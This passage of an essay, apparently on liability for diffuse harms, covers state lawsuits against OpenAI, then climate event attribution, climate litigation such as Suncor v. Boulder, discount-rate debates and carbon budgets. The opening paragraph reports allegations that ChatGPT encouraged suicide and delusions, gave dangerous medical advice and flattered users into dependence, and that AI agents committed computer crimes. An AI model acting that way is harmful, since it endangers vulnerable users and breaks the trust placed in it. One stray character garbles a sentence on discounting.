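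The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and flattered users to make them dependent on it. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite AI agents that allegedly committed computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested such agents. No jury has yet weighed these allegations. California courts have grouped many of the private injury suits, so a mass tort is already forming.

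Section 230 may not help OpenAI much, because it covers content that somebody else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Bradley Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, reports that legal experts think the provision does not apply to AI, and Stan reports that courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots. It might still apply when a chatbot quotes a website, because the words are another person's, and companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. But the states' main charge depends on neither point, because Section 230 does not cover what a company says about its own product.

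AI companies have also warned publicly about the dangers of their technology. Plaintiffs in product liability cases often have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and these warnings help them do so. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to press for less candour as a result. That would be a loss, because governments depend on these companies for much of what they know about the risks. The companies could answer that frequent warnings show they took the danger seriously.

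### Paying after the harm

The tobacco settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year treats a dollar due in 34 years as about seven cents today, so even a very large penalty hardly affects what it does now. The managers who made the decisions will usually have left by then, too. Meta settled only five years after newspapers first reported its internal research on teenagers. At the same discount rate, a dollar due in five years is worth 68 cents today, so the penalty is a much better deterrent if the company expects to be caught. But Olson points out that a product can spread across the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate, and companies release many generations of AI models in five years.

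Companies sometimes change course before any judgment. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personas, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after a mother sued it over her son's suicide. It later settled that case and several others. Regulators and the press were also pressing it, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone, but it came much faster than any in the history of tobacco.

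That suit concerned one boy, with a record of his messages and a known date of death. The eight states' complaints against OpenAI also mention harm to people's critical thinking, which is more like the way lead lowered children's test scores by a few points. Nobody can say which users this harm has affected or how much it has cost a state, and a court can't calculate a state's losses until researchers can estimate the size of the effect.

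## From 2003: linking single disasters to climate change

A court that awards damages for a flood has to know how much the defendant contributed to it. Until the early 2000s, climate scientists said nobody could blame a single event on climate change. They explained that warming makes heatwaves and heavy rain more common, but that such weather also happened before people burned coal.

In January 2003, as the River Thames rose towards the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, a Met Office representative said on the radio that it was impossible to attribute the flood to greenhouse gases. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether this was impossible in principle or only for the time being, and whether anyone would ever be able to sue over damage to the climate. He proposed asking how much past emissions had raised the risk of such a flood, which scientists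 had some hope of answering.

### Comparing two climates

Event attribution means estimating how much climate change altered the likelihood or strength of a particular extreme event. Researchers first define the event, for example as five days in a certain region with an average temperature above 30°C. They then estimate its yearly probability in today's climate, p₁, and in a climate without human-caused warming, p₀. The probability ratio is p₁ / p₀, and the share of today's risk that is attributable to warming is:

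1 − p₀ / p₁

Suppose that warming has raised the yearly chance of a heatwave from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, a probability ratio of 5. Over a hundred years of today's climate, people could expect five such heatwaves instead of one. Warming therefore accounts for 80% of the risk, though nobody can say which four of the five would not have happened without it. The same arithmetic gives the share of smokers' lung cancer that is due to smoking. In both cases, a ratio above 2 matters most in civil courts, because it means that more than half of the risk is attributable to the warming or the smoking.

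Nobody can observe p₀ directly. Researchers estimate it by running climate models with and without human influence, or by fitting a curve to past temperatures in the region. The centre of the curve moves with G, the rise in global average temperature since the late nineteenth century:

centre of the curve = a + b × G

The records determine a and b. Setting G to its present value gives p₁, and setting it to zero gives p₀.

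The ratio depends heavily on how rare the event is. Suppose a region's temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and warming has moved the whole curve up by 1°C. The probability of a heatwave 2°C above today's average has then risen from 0.13% to 2.3%, a ratio of about 17. For a heatwave 3°C above today's average, the ratio is about 43, although the region has warmed by the same amount. Researchers therefore also report the change in intensity, meaning how much cooler an equally rare event would have been without warming. In this example, it is 1°C for both heatwaves.

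### From one European summer to rapid studies

Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Allen applied the method to the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people. They studied the average summer temperature over a large part of Europe, not the deadliest days in August, and defined the event as a summer hotter than any since 1851 except 2003 itself. They found that greenhouse gas emissions had at least doubled the risk of such a summer and more likely quadrupled it, according to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004). Allen said that the share of the risk attributable to emissions was approaching the level at which a court might hold emitters responsible.

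That study appeared more than a year after the heatwave. World Weather Attribution, a network of scientists that Friederike Otto and Geert Jan van Oldenborgh founded in the mid-2010s, usually publishes within days or weeks of an event. Its researchers choose events mainly by how much harm they do, and set each event's boundaries to match where and when people suffered. They fit a curve to the weather records, discard climate models that reproduce the region's weather badly, and combine the remaining models with the records. They also examine why people were vulnerable.

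Attribution studies sometimes find that climate change contributed little to a disaster. In 2021 the head of the World Food Programme blamed climate change for hunger in southern Madagascar, but World Weather Attribution found that warming had done little to cause the drought and that poverty was a major factor in the hunger.

Speed matters politically because a heatwave can act as a focusing event only for a problem that people connect with it. A rapid study can make that connection while journalists are still covering the heat.

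Scientists' confidence in these links has grown more for some kinds of weather than for others. In 2016 the US National Academies concluded that researchers could estimate the influence of climate change on some heatwaves, droughts and heavy rain. They wanted more research on smaller and shorter events such as hurricanes and thunderstorms, according to Eurasia Review's *Extreme Weather Events In Context Of Climate Change*. In their 2026 report, they find "a direct and well-understood impact" on extreme heat and rainfall, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026). They also recommend applying several methods to the same event, according to Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame*.

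### 213 heatwaves and 180 producers

Most attribution studies examine one event and attribute it only to climate change in general. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied many heatwaves and linked them to the emissions of major carbon producers. They took the 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 listed in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and excluded 13 that failed statistical checks. For each of the rest, they fitted curves to two sets of weather records and to simulations from as many as ten climate models.

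Warming had made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. The smallest increase in likelihood was 22%, for a heatwave in India in 2006. The median heatwave of 2000–2009 had become about 20 times more likely than in 1850–1900, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. The median increase in intensity rose more steadily, from 1.4°C in the first decade to 1.7°C in the second and 2.2°C in 2020–2023. Quilcaille and colleagues call 55 of the heatwaves, about a quarter, virtually impossible without climate change, because they had become at least 10,000 times more likely.

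They then divided responsibility among the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. These "carbon majors" include companies such as ExxonMobil, state-owned firms such as Saudi Aramco, and whole national industries such as coal in China and the former Soviet Union. Together they account for 57% of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850.

The researchers calculated one producer's share by running a simplified climate model with everybody's emissions, then without that producer's, and feeding the difference in global temperature into the curve for each heatwave. The share depends on the order in which emissions are counted, because the same small amount of warming adds more to the probability when the world is already hot. They therefore averaged two results, one from removing the producer's emissions from the actual world and one from adding them to a world without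 the other contributors' emissions.

By this method, the 180 producers caused 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of global warming by 2023, and about half of the added heat in heatwaves. The 14 largest contributed about as much to global warming as the other 166 combined.

Even the emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. For the former Soviet Union, the number was 53.

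A company can have "made a heatwave possible" in this sense while contributing little to it. Suppose that a heatwave had a yearly chance of one in a billion before industrialization and has a chance of 1 in 100 now. A company that caused a thousandth of the increase added a chance of about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. But without the company, today's chance would be only 0.1% lower, and with that company's contribution alone, such a heatwave would be expected about once every 100,000 years. No producer added more than 0.18°C to any of the 213 heatwaves.

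### How firm the numbers are

Researchers have to decide where an event begins and ends, and the choice changes their results. For the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, Quilcaille and colleagues used the area that EM-DAT lists for the United States, which leaves out British Columbia in Canada, and averaged temperatures over five days. They estimated that warming had made the heatwave 3.1°C hotter. An earlier study with a different definition found 2.0°C. Neither estimate is wrong, so in a lawsuit the plaintiff could cite the higher one and the defendant the lower.

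Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that two seemingly contradictory studies of the 2010 heatwave in Russia could both be right. One had concluded that the heat was mainly natural, and the other that it would probably not have happened without warming. Natural variation explained most of the heatwave's intensity, while warming had roughly tripled the chance of heat that intense.

The intervals for rare events are very wide, because researchers have only about 70 years of good records from which to estimate probabilities of one in thousands. For the Pacific Northwest heatwave, the central estimate of the probability ratio is more than 10,000, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 7. The estimate that 55 heatwaves were virtually impossible without warming has an interval of 7 to 158, or 3% to 74% of the total. Even if the ratio for the Pacific Northwest heatwave were 7, warming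 would account for six-sevenths of the risk, so it is much more certain that warming raised the risk than by how much.

The list of heatwaves is incomplete too. Only nine of the 226 came from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, because EM-DAT depends on reports of damage and deaths that many governments do not collect. Victims in these regions would find it hardest to get an attribution study to use in court. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and their Impacts* (2026) also deals with how to extend the method to regions with little data, according to its announcement.

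The division among producers depends on a non-scientific decision about who is responsible for emissions. Quilcaille and colleagues charge each producer with all the emissions from its products, including those from fuel that customers burned. Oil companies object that drivers, airlines and power stations chose to burn the fuel and benefited from it. Assigning emissions to whoever burned the fuel would shift most of them from the producers to their customers, and a court that accepted both methods could make two defendants pay for the same ton. Quilcaille and colleagues present their approach as a modelling choice that leaves room for other views of responsibility.

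Linking the damage to climate change takes a further step after linking the weather. Patrick Brown argued in *When the fraction of attributable risk does not inform the impact* (2023) that people cannot simply multiply the losses by the share of the risk attributable to warming to find the losses it caused. If a heatwave kills 1,000 people, and without warming it would have been 2°C cooler and killed 700, warming caused 300 of the deaths, even if a heatwave that hot would have been almost impossible without it.

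In 2025, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin tried to estimate losses directly. They calculated that emissions linked to Chevron had very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in economic losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. A judge who has to name a sum would find this range hard to use, because its upper end is more than four times its lower end.

### Climate damages in court

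A German court has come closest to accepting Allen's idea. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house lies below a glacial lake, sued the power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, which was his estimate of the company's share of historical emissions. In May 2025 the court, in Hamm, accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad, but it dismissed the claim because experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1%. The court therefore did not have to decide how much of the danger RWE had caused.

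In the same month, Misti Leon sued seven oil companies in Washington State over the death of her mother, Juliana Leon, in the Pacific Northwest heatwave. The suit has a single victim, a date and a heatwave that several teams have studied, so it avoids many of the difficulties of suing over a risk that builds slowly. But lawyers would still have to answer Brown's objection, because Juliana Leon might also have died in a heatwave that was 3°C cooler.

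Most American suits come from governments and cover many kinds of damage at once. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies Appeal* (2026) counts more than 30 pending cases by states, tribes and local governments. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in April 2018. Boulder's governments want the companies to share the cost of floods, fires, droughts and heat, and accuse them of knowingly changing the climate while concealing the danger. In May 2025, Colorado's highest court voted five to two to let the case continue. No case of this kind has gone to trial, according to Legal Planet, a blog by law professors.

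The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026. The main issue is whether federal law "precludes" state-law claims over the effects of emissions from other states and countries (U.S. Supreme Court, *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, 2026). That question has little to do with attribution. The companies say that the Clean Air Act leaves emissions to the federal government and that the Constitution prevents one state from applying its law to the whole world. The Trump administration supports them, although the EPA has disavowed its authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

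Justice Elena Kagan suggested that Boulder's suit was "Chapter 3", after tobacco and opioids. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that it was "a different book" because the harms were spread across the world (Whitehurst and Daly, 2026, *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits*). Chief Justice John Roberts noted that state courts often hear cases about conduct with nationwide effects, but also worried that a win for Boulder would lead a municipality in every state to sue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought that any business could become a defendant.

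Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception: "This case is not about emissions" (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). That helps with the federal question, because the Clean Air Act does not regulate what companies tell their customers. But it makes causation harder to prove. Attribution studies compare today's world with one in which a company's emissions never happened. If the wrong was deception, the right comparison is with a world in which the company sold oil honestly, and nobody knows how much less oil people would have burned.

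Accounts of the hearing differed. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubting Boulder's case, while Drugmand stressed several justices' doubts about the companies' broadest constitutional argument. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported both kinds of doubt, which is probably the fairest summary.

The court has not yet ruled, but a decision should come before summer 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil stocks, withdrew from the case a week before the hearing. The other eight justices could therefore split evenly, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. They could also decide that they have no power to hear the case until the Colorado courts have finished with it.

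Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes several other possible outcomes in Legal Planet. A narrow ruling for the companies might end the claims over emissions but let the claims over deception continue. A broad ruling would end dozens of suits and could help defendants argue that state courts have no role in other diffuse harms that cross borders. Those might eventually include harm from AI systems. Republicans in Congress have also introduced bills to shield fossil-fuel companies from such suits, so juries may never hear the improved scientific evidence.

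### Does attribution change minds?

The summary of the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026) describes attribution as useful for public understanding and policy. There is reasonable evidence that it affects understanding. In an experiment published in 2024 by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues, Americans who read how much climate change had raised the odds of a recent heatwave became more likely to believe that it had contributed to the heatwave. In focus groups in Britain, Joshua Ettinger and colleagues (2021) found that people were interested in results about weather they remembered, but some struggled with the mathematics.

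People can believe a fact they have just read and still not support a carbon tax. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published the largest relevant survey in 2025, covering 71,922 people in 68 countries. People who connected extreme weather with climate change were more supportive of five climate policies. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support, so disasters alone do not seem to persuade people to back these policies.

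These results fit two explanations equally well: attribution may turn experience of bad weather into support for climate policy, as hoped, or people who already favour such policy may be quicker to see climate change in the weather. The survey also measured people's beliefs, but not whether they had heard of an attribution study.

Attribution may even distract from other causes. Myanna Lahsen and Jesse Ribot argued in 2022 that blaming disasters on the climate can excuse officials who allowed building on flood plains or neglected the poor. World Weather Attribution also studies vulnerability, which partly answers this criticism, but a probability ratio fits in a headline more easily than a description of a city's drains.

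The clearest examples of the kind of policy Allen imagined are laws that Vermont and New York passed in 2024, which charge large fossil-fuel producers for part of each state's climate costs. The Trump administration sued both states over the laws in 2025. Each producer's share is based on its emissions, so the laws depend more on records of fuel sales than on probability ratios for particular disasters. Vermont passed its law less than a year after severe floods, which may have influenced legislators more than any study of them did.

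## From 2006: discount rates, temperature targets and carbon budgets

The Vermont and New York laws charge producers for past emissions. A government deciding how fast to cut future emissions has to compare the cost of cuts now with the damage they would prevent decades or centuries later. Economists make this comparison with a discount rate, and in 2006 they disagreed over how high it should be. Governments set a temperature limit instead of waiting for economists to agree, and scientists calculated how much carbon dioxide could be emitted within that limit.

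### How discounting works

Damage of D dollars in t years, discounted at a yearly rate r, has a present value of:

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

One million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $20,000 at 4%. A government using the lower rate would therefore spend over twelve times as much to prevent it. For damage 200 years away, it would spend nearly 160 times as much.

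Climate economists usually build the rate from three parts:

r = δ + η × g

The first part, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less somebody's welfare counts for each year it is delayed. The的 term g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If people in 2126 are much richer than people today, an extra dollar will matter less to them, and η measures how much less. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

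The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) notes that this rate was much lower than those in traditional climate models. Stern saw no ethical reason to give people less weight because they are born later, so his δ allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. A δ of 0.1% per year implies an almost 10% chance of extinction per century.

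Pure time preference is easy to confuse with the discount rate. Stern discounted future money, almost entirely because he expected people to be richer later. Quiggin (2006) complained in *Reviewing the Stern Review again* that a *New York Times* article had implied that Stern hardly discounted future money at all.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The *Stern Review* concluded that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of global GDP a year, and perhaps 20%, "now and forever", while strong action would cost about 1%. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, agreed with the *Review* on the direction of policy and on the need to price emissions. But in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) objected that the *Review*'s call for deep, immediate cuts resulted from its near-zero δ.

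In most earlier models, the best policy had been what Nordhaus calls a climate-policy ramp, with modest emission cuts at first and much deeper ones later. The reasoning is that investment in machines, education and research, including research on clean energy, currently earns higher returns than deep emission cuts. A society that makes these investments first will be richer when it makes the expensive cuts.

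Nordhaus also traced how the *Review* had turned distant losses into a large loss "now". In one of its more pessimistic scenarios, average losses are below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The *Review* converted these into a steady loss of 14.4% a year. That figure is so high mainly because the centuries after 2200 counted almost as much as the present.

To show how strange the results can be, Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the *Review*'s method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today to remove it. With the *Review*'s values for δ and η, the answer seems to be closer to 8%, but his point still holds. All the years after 2200 together carry as much weight as about 820 present years when δ is 0.1%, compared with about four when δ is 1.5%.

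Nordhaus preferred values of δ and η that made the discount rate match actual returns on investments. He later used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of about 2% give a rate of 5.5%. At that rate, a million dollars of damage in 100 years is worth less than $5,000 today. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) found that Stern's conclusions depended on combining a near-zero δ with a particular assumption about η. Using Stern's values in his own model raised the recommended carbon price for 2015 about tenfold, but when he kept Stern's δ and raised η to 3, the price fell almost to its original level.

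The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta also objected to Stern's choice of η. Dasgupta (2006) concluded that Stern's case for immediate action followed more from views about fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate. He tested Stern's values by asking how much people should save. If investments earn 4% a year and nothing else makes people richer, those values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income for their descendants. With η at 3, the share falls to about a third.

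Market returns are a weaker guide to the discount rate than Nordhaus suggests, because people who will be born in 2150 don't take part in today's markets. Someone who would rather have a holiday now than in ten years is impatient about their own life, which doesn't entitle them to give other people's lives less weight. Nordhaus's better argument is that money invested elsewhere might help future people more. But this works only if someone invests the money and passes the proceeds on, and no government has set up an investment fund to compensate the victims of warming.

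Economists have since moved towards the middle. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting for a 2018 study. The median expert recommended a long-term rate of 2%, and more than 90% could accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Even small differences within that range greatly change estimates of climate damage. In 2023 the EPA put the damage from one ton of carbon dioxide at $120 with a rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%.

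### Weitzman and the worst cases

Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought Stern might be "right for the wrong reasons". In a 2009 paper, Weitzman argued that economists were concentrating on the most likely outcomes, but that a small chance of catastrophe could matter more than the discount rate.

Suppose economists list possible outcomes, each ten times as damaging as the one before. If each is also a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to expected damage as the one before, and the total soon settles. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total keeps growing for as long as they add worse cases.

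The second pattern is called a fat tail. Weitzman argued that climate risk has one because scientists must estimate even the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, so they cannot safely assign tiny probabilities to extreme warming. He also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, and people should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

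Nordhaus replied that the result depends on this extreme assumption about welfare, since people routinely accept small risks of death. Governments can also learn and change course before the worst happens. Weitzman did not take the infinite answer literally either. If economists cap the loss, the answer becomes finite but depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to choose.

The physical evidence has weakened Weitzman's argument somewhat. He used a probability of about 5% that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, including slow feedbacks. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, excluding the slowest feedbacks. But the argument is still a reason to treat climate policy as insurance. If the worst cases dominate the calculation and nobody can estimate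 their cost, setting a limit that keeps them unlikely is a reasonable substitute for calculating the ideal amount of warming.

### Two degrees, then one and a half

Nordhaus was probably also the first to suggest a 2°C limit. In a 1975 paper, he observed that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He proposed staying within that range, though he found this way of choosing a limit deeply unsatisfactory.

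In 1990 a group convened by the Stockholm Environment Institute warned that the risks of grave damage would rise rapidly beyond 2°C of warming. A German government advisory council derived a similar limit from the range of past climates in 1995, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C the next year.

Negotiators from most other countries accepted the 2°C target only in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which called it "the scientific view", as Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) point out. The full conference adopted it in Cancún a year later. The phrase was misleading because scientists can estimate what will happen to coral reefs or harvests at 2°C, but they have no special authority to say how much of that damage is acceptable.

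Small island states had demanded a limit of 1.5°C in Copenhagen because they expected rising seas to make parts of their territory uninhabitable at 2°C. A UN review from 2013 to 2015 supported them, concluding that 2°C was not safe. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let countries choose their own pledges, but governments collectively promised to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

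Governments chose the 1.5°C goal before most of the research that now supports it was done. Few scientists had studied that level of warming closely, so governments asked the IPCC for a report. The report, published in 2018, projected that 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C.

### From a temperature to a budget

To work out from a temperature limit how much coal its power stations may burn, a government needs to know how emissions relate to warming. In 2009 several research groups, one of them led by Myles Allen, showed that warming is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and that it hardly matters when they emitted it.

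This is partly a coincidence. Each extra ton in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because carbon dioxide already absorbs much of the radiation it can absorb. But as the ocean and plants take up more carbon, they absorb a smaller share of each new ton, so more of it stays in the air. These two effects roughly cancel. Temperatures stay roughly level after emissions stop because two other effects also roughly cancel. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but it also absorbs less heat, which warms the surface.

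A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a stated warming. Forster and colleagues calculate it each year. They start with the average human-caused warming of the past decade, which was 1.24°C for 2016–2025, and expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C. Each 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the amount people could emit, counted from the middle of that decade, is:

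(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tons

People had emitted 213 billion of these tons by the end of 2025, and Forster and colleagues subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tons, but the published result is 130 billion.

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, and people emitted about 42 billion tons of carbon dioxide that year. At that rate, the 130-billion-ton budget would last about three years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero in about six years to stay within it. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a budget of only 30 billion tons for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, which is less than a year of emissions. IGCC's policymaker briefing *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026) says the budget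 for 1.7°C would last about 12 years at current emissions.

### Why the budget did not shrink

Mercator Ocean's *Key indicators of global climate change* shows that the previous year's edition also gave 130 billion tons, counted from the start of 2025. According to Climate Change Tracker, the estimate stayed the same because human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset another year of emissions.

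Small changes in the temperature estimate have this effect because so little of the budget is left. A hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 billion tons, or half a year of emissions. Human-caused warming had been 1.36°C in 2024, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, so it rose by 0.01°C in a year when the recent trend would have added almost 0.03°C. The difference is worth nearly 40 billion tons. (The budget uses ten-year averages, so this comparison is only rough.)

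Revisions can also go the other way. The IPCC's budget was 500 billion tons from the start of 2020, and it has since shrunk by 370 billion. People emitted about 250 billion of that. Most of the remaining reduction came when scientists concluded that cleaner air would remove more of the cooling haze that hides some of the warming.

Another team, the Global Carbon Project, estimated 150 billion tons in November 2026 (*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). That was down from the team's previous figure of 170 billion (Friedlingstein, *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, 2026), so it is not an improvement on 130 billion. Both teams' estimates are less certain than they look. Forster and colleagues assume that methane emissions will fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, and say that success or failure in cutting pollutants other than carbon dioxide could change the budget by about 200 billion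 tons in either direction, which is more than the whole remaining budget.

A carbon budget is therefore a poor countdown clock, but whatever its size, it implies that net emissions must eventually reach zero.

### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

A limit might also help governments cooperate. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups played for real money. Each player could keep money or contribute it to a common effort, and if the group contributed too little, everyone suffered a large loss. Some groups knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, while others knew only that the amount lay within a certain range.

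Players who knew the threshold almost always avoided the loss, even if they did not know how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was.

In a simplified version, ten players must together contribute 150 chips, each costing the contributor €1, or each player loses €15. If they would otherwise contribute exactly 150, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody wants to withhold. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Withholding one chip still saves the player €1, but it raises the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. Each player therefore does better by withholding, although each withheld chip costs the group €1.50 on average.

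The result depends on how wide the range is. If the players know the threshold to within a range of 10 chips, withholding one chip raises the risk by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so contributing pays again. In this example, contributing pays only when the range is narrower than 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction in a second experiment and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line.

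Governments can't create a known threshold by agreeing on a number. A country whose emissions push warming slightly past 2°C is not certain to trigger a catastrophe, and its negotiators know this. For the threshold to be known, scientists would have to locate a real tipping point, such as the irreversible loss of an ice sheet, far more precisely than they can now. Still, groups in later experiments contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none, so warnings about dangerous thresholds may help.

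The experiments also leave out much of real climate politics, in which countries differ in wealth and exposure, negotiate for decades, and can punish each other through trade. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right that the main conflict is between winners and losers within countries, even a precisely known threshold would not persuade a coal company to close its mines.

### Arbitrary numbers with real effects

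The political scientist David Victor and the climate scientist Charles Kennel argued in 2014 that governments should abandon the 2°C goal. They thought the goal was practically unachievable and said it had let politicians pretend to act while doing little. They also considered average temperature a poor measure of the planet's health and proposed tracking several "vital signs", such as ocean heat.

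Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, made a related criticism in 2015. He argued that as emissions kept rising, modellers made the target still look achievable by assuming that later generations would remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Politicians could then say there was still just enough time to act, however long they waited.

The 1.5°C target is arbitrary in the sense that nothing special is known to happen at exactly that temperature. The same is true of a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are also chosen. A more serious criticism of the temperature targets is that they gave governments an excuse for delay.

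The best evidence against this charge comes from law. In 2008 Britain passed a Climate Change Act with binding five-year carbon budgets, and in 2019 Parliament tightened its 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero after official advisers had reconsidered it in light of the Paris Agreement. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court used a national carbon budget, derived from the Paris limits, to judge the country's climate law. It found that the law would leave so little of the budget for after 2030 that later cuts could severely restrict people's freedom. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal countries had agreed on.

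The German case is especially convincing because the judges needed a number to reach their decision. They could not have concluded from a general duty to protect the climate that too little of the carbon budget would be left after 2030. But a stricter legal target does not guarantee that emissions will fall.

There is less evidence about investment. Manthos Delis and colleagues found that banks began to charge companies with large fossil-fuel reserves slightly more for loans after 2015. The timing fits the Paris Agreement, though the study cannot separate the effect of the temperature limit from that of the rest of the treaty or of lenders' other concerns about oil and coal. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and falling prices probably explain much of that growth.

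Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in 2006–2015 to 0.3% a year in 2016–2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Total emissions are still likely to reach a record 43.3 billion tons in 2026. The targets probably helped to slow the growth by giving courts, legislators and campaigners a common standard, but nobody has measured how much of the slowdown they caused.

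### After the limit

In October 2026 UNEP concluded that warming would exceed 1.5°C whatever governments do. The year 2024 was 1.52°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but warming has not formally passed the limit, which applies to averages over several decades because a single year can be unusually hot for natural reasons. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030.

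UNEP now treats 1.5°C as a level to return to. In its new "lowest possible" scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and falls back to 1.5°C by 2100, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%, even if governments carried them out in full.

The revision partly confirms the critics' fears. UNEP measures an "emissions gap" between what countries have pledged and what the target requires. The UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) gives a 2035 gap of 16 billion tons under the new 1.5°C scenario, down from 25 billion under the old one, which assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. More than a third of the gap disappeared because UNEP moved the starting date. UNEP had little choice, since 2020 has passed, but a government could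 present the smaller number as progress.

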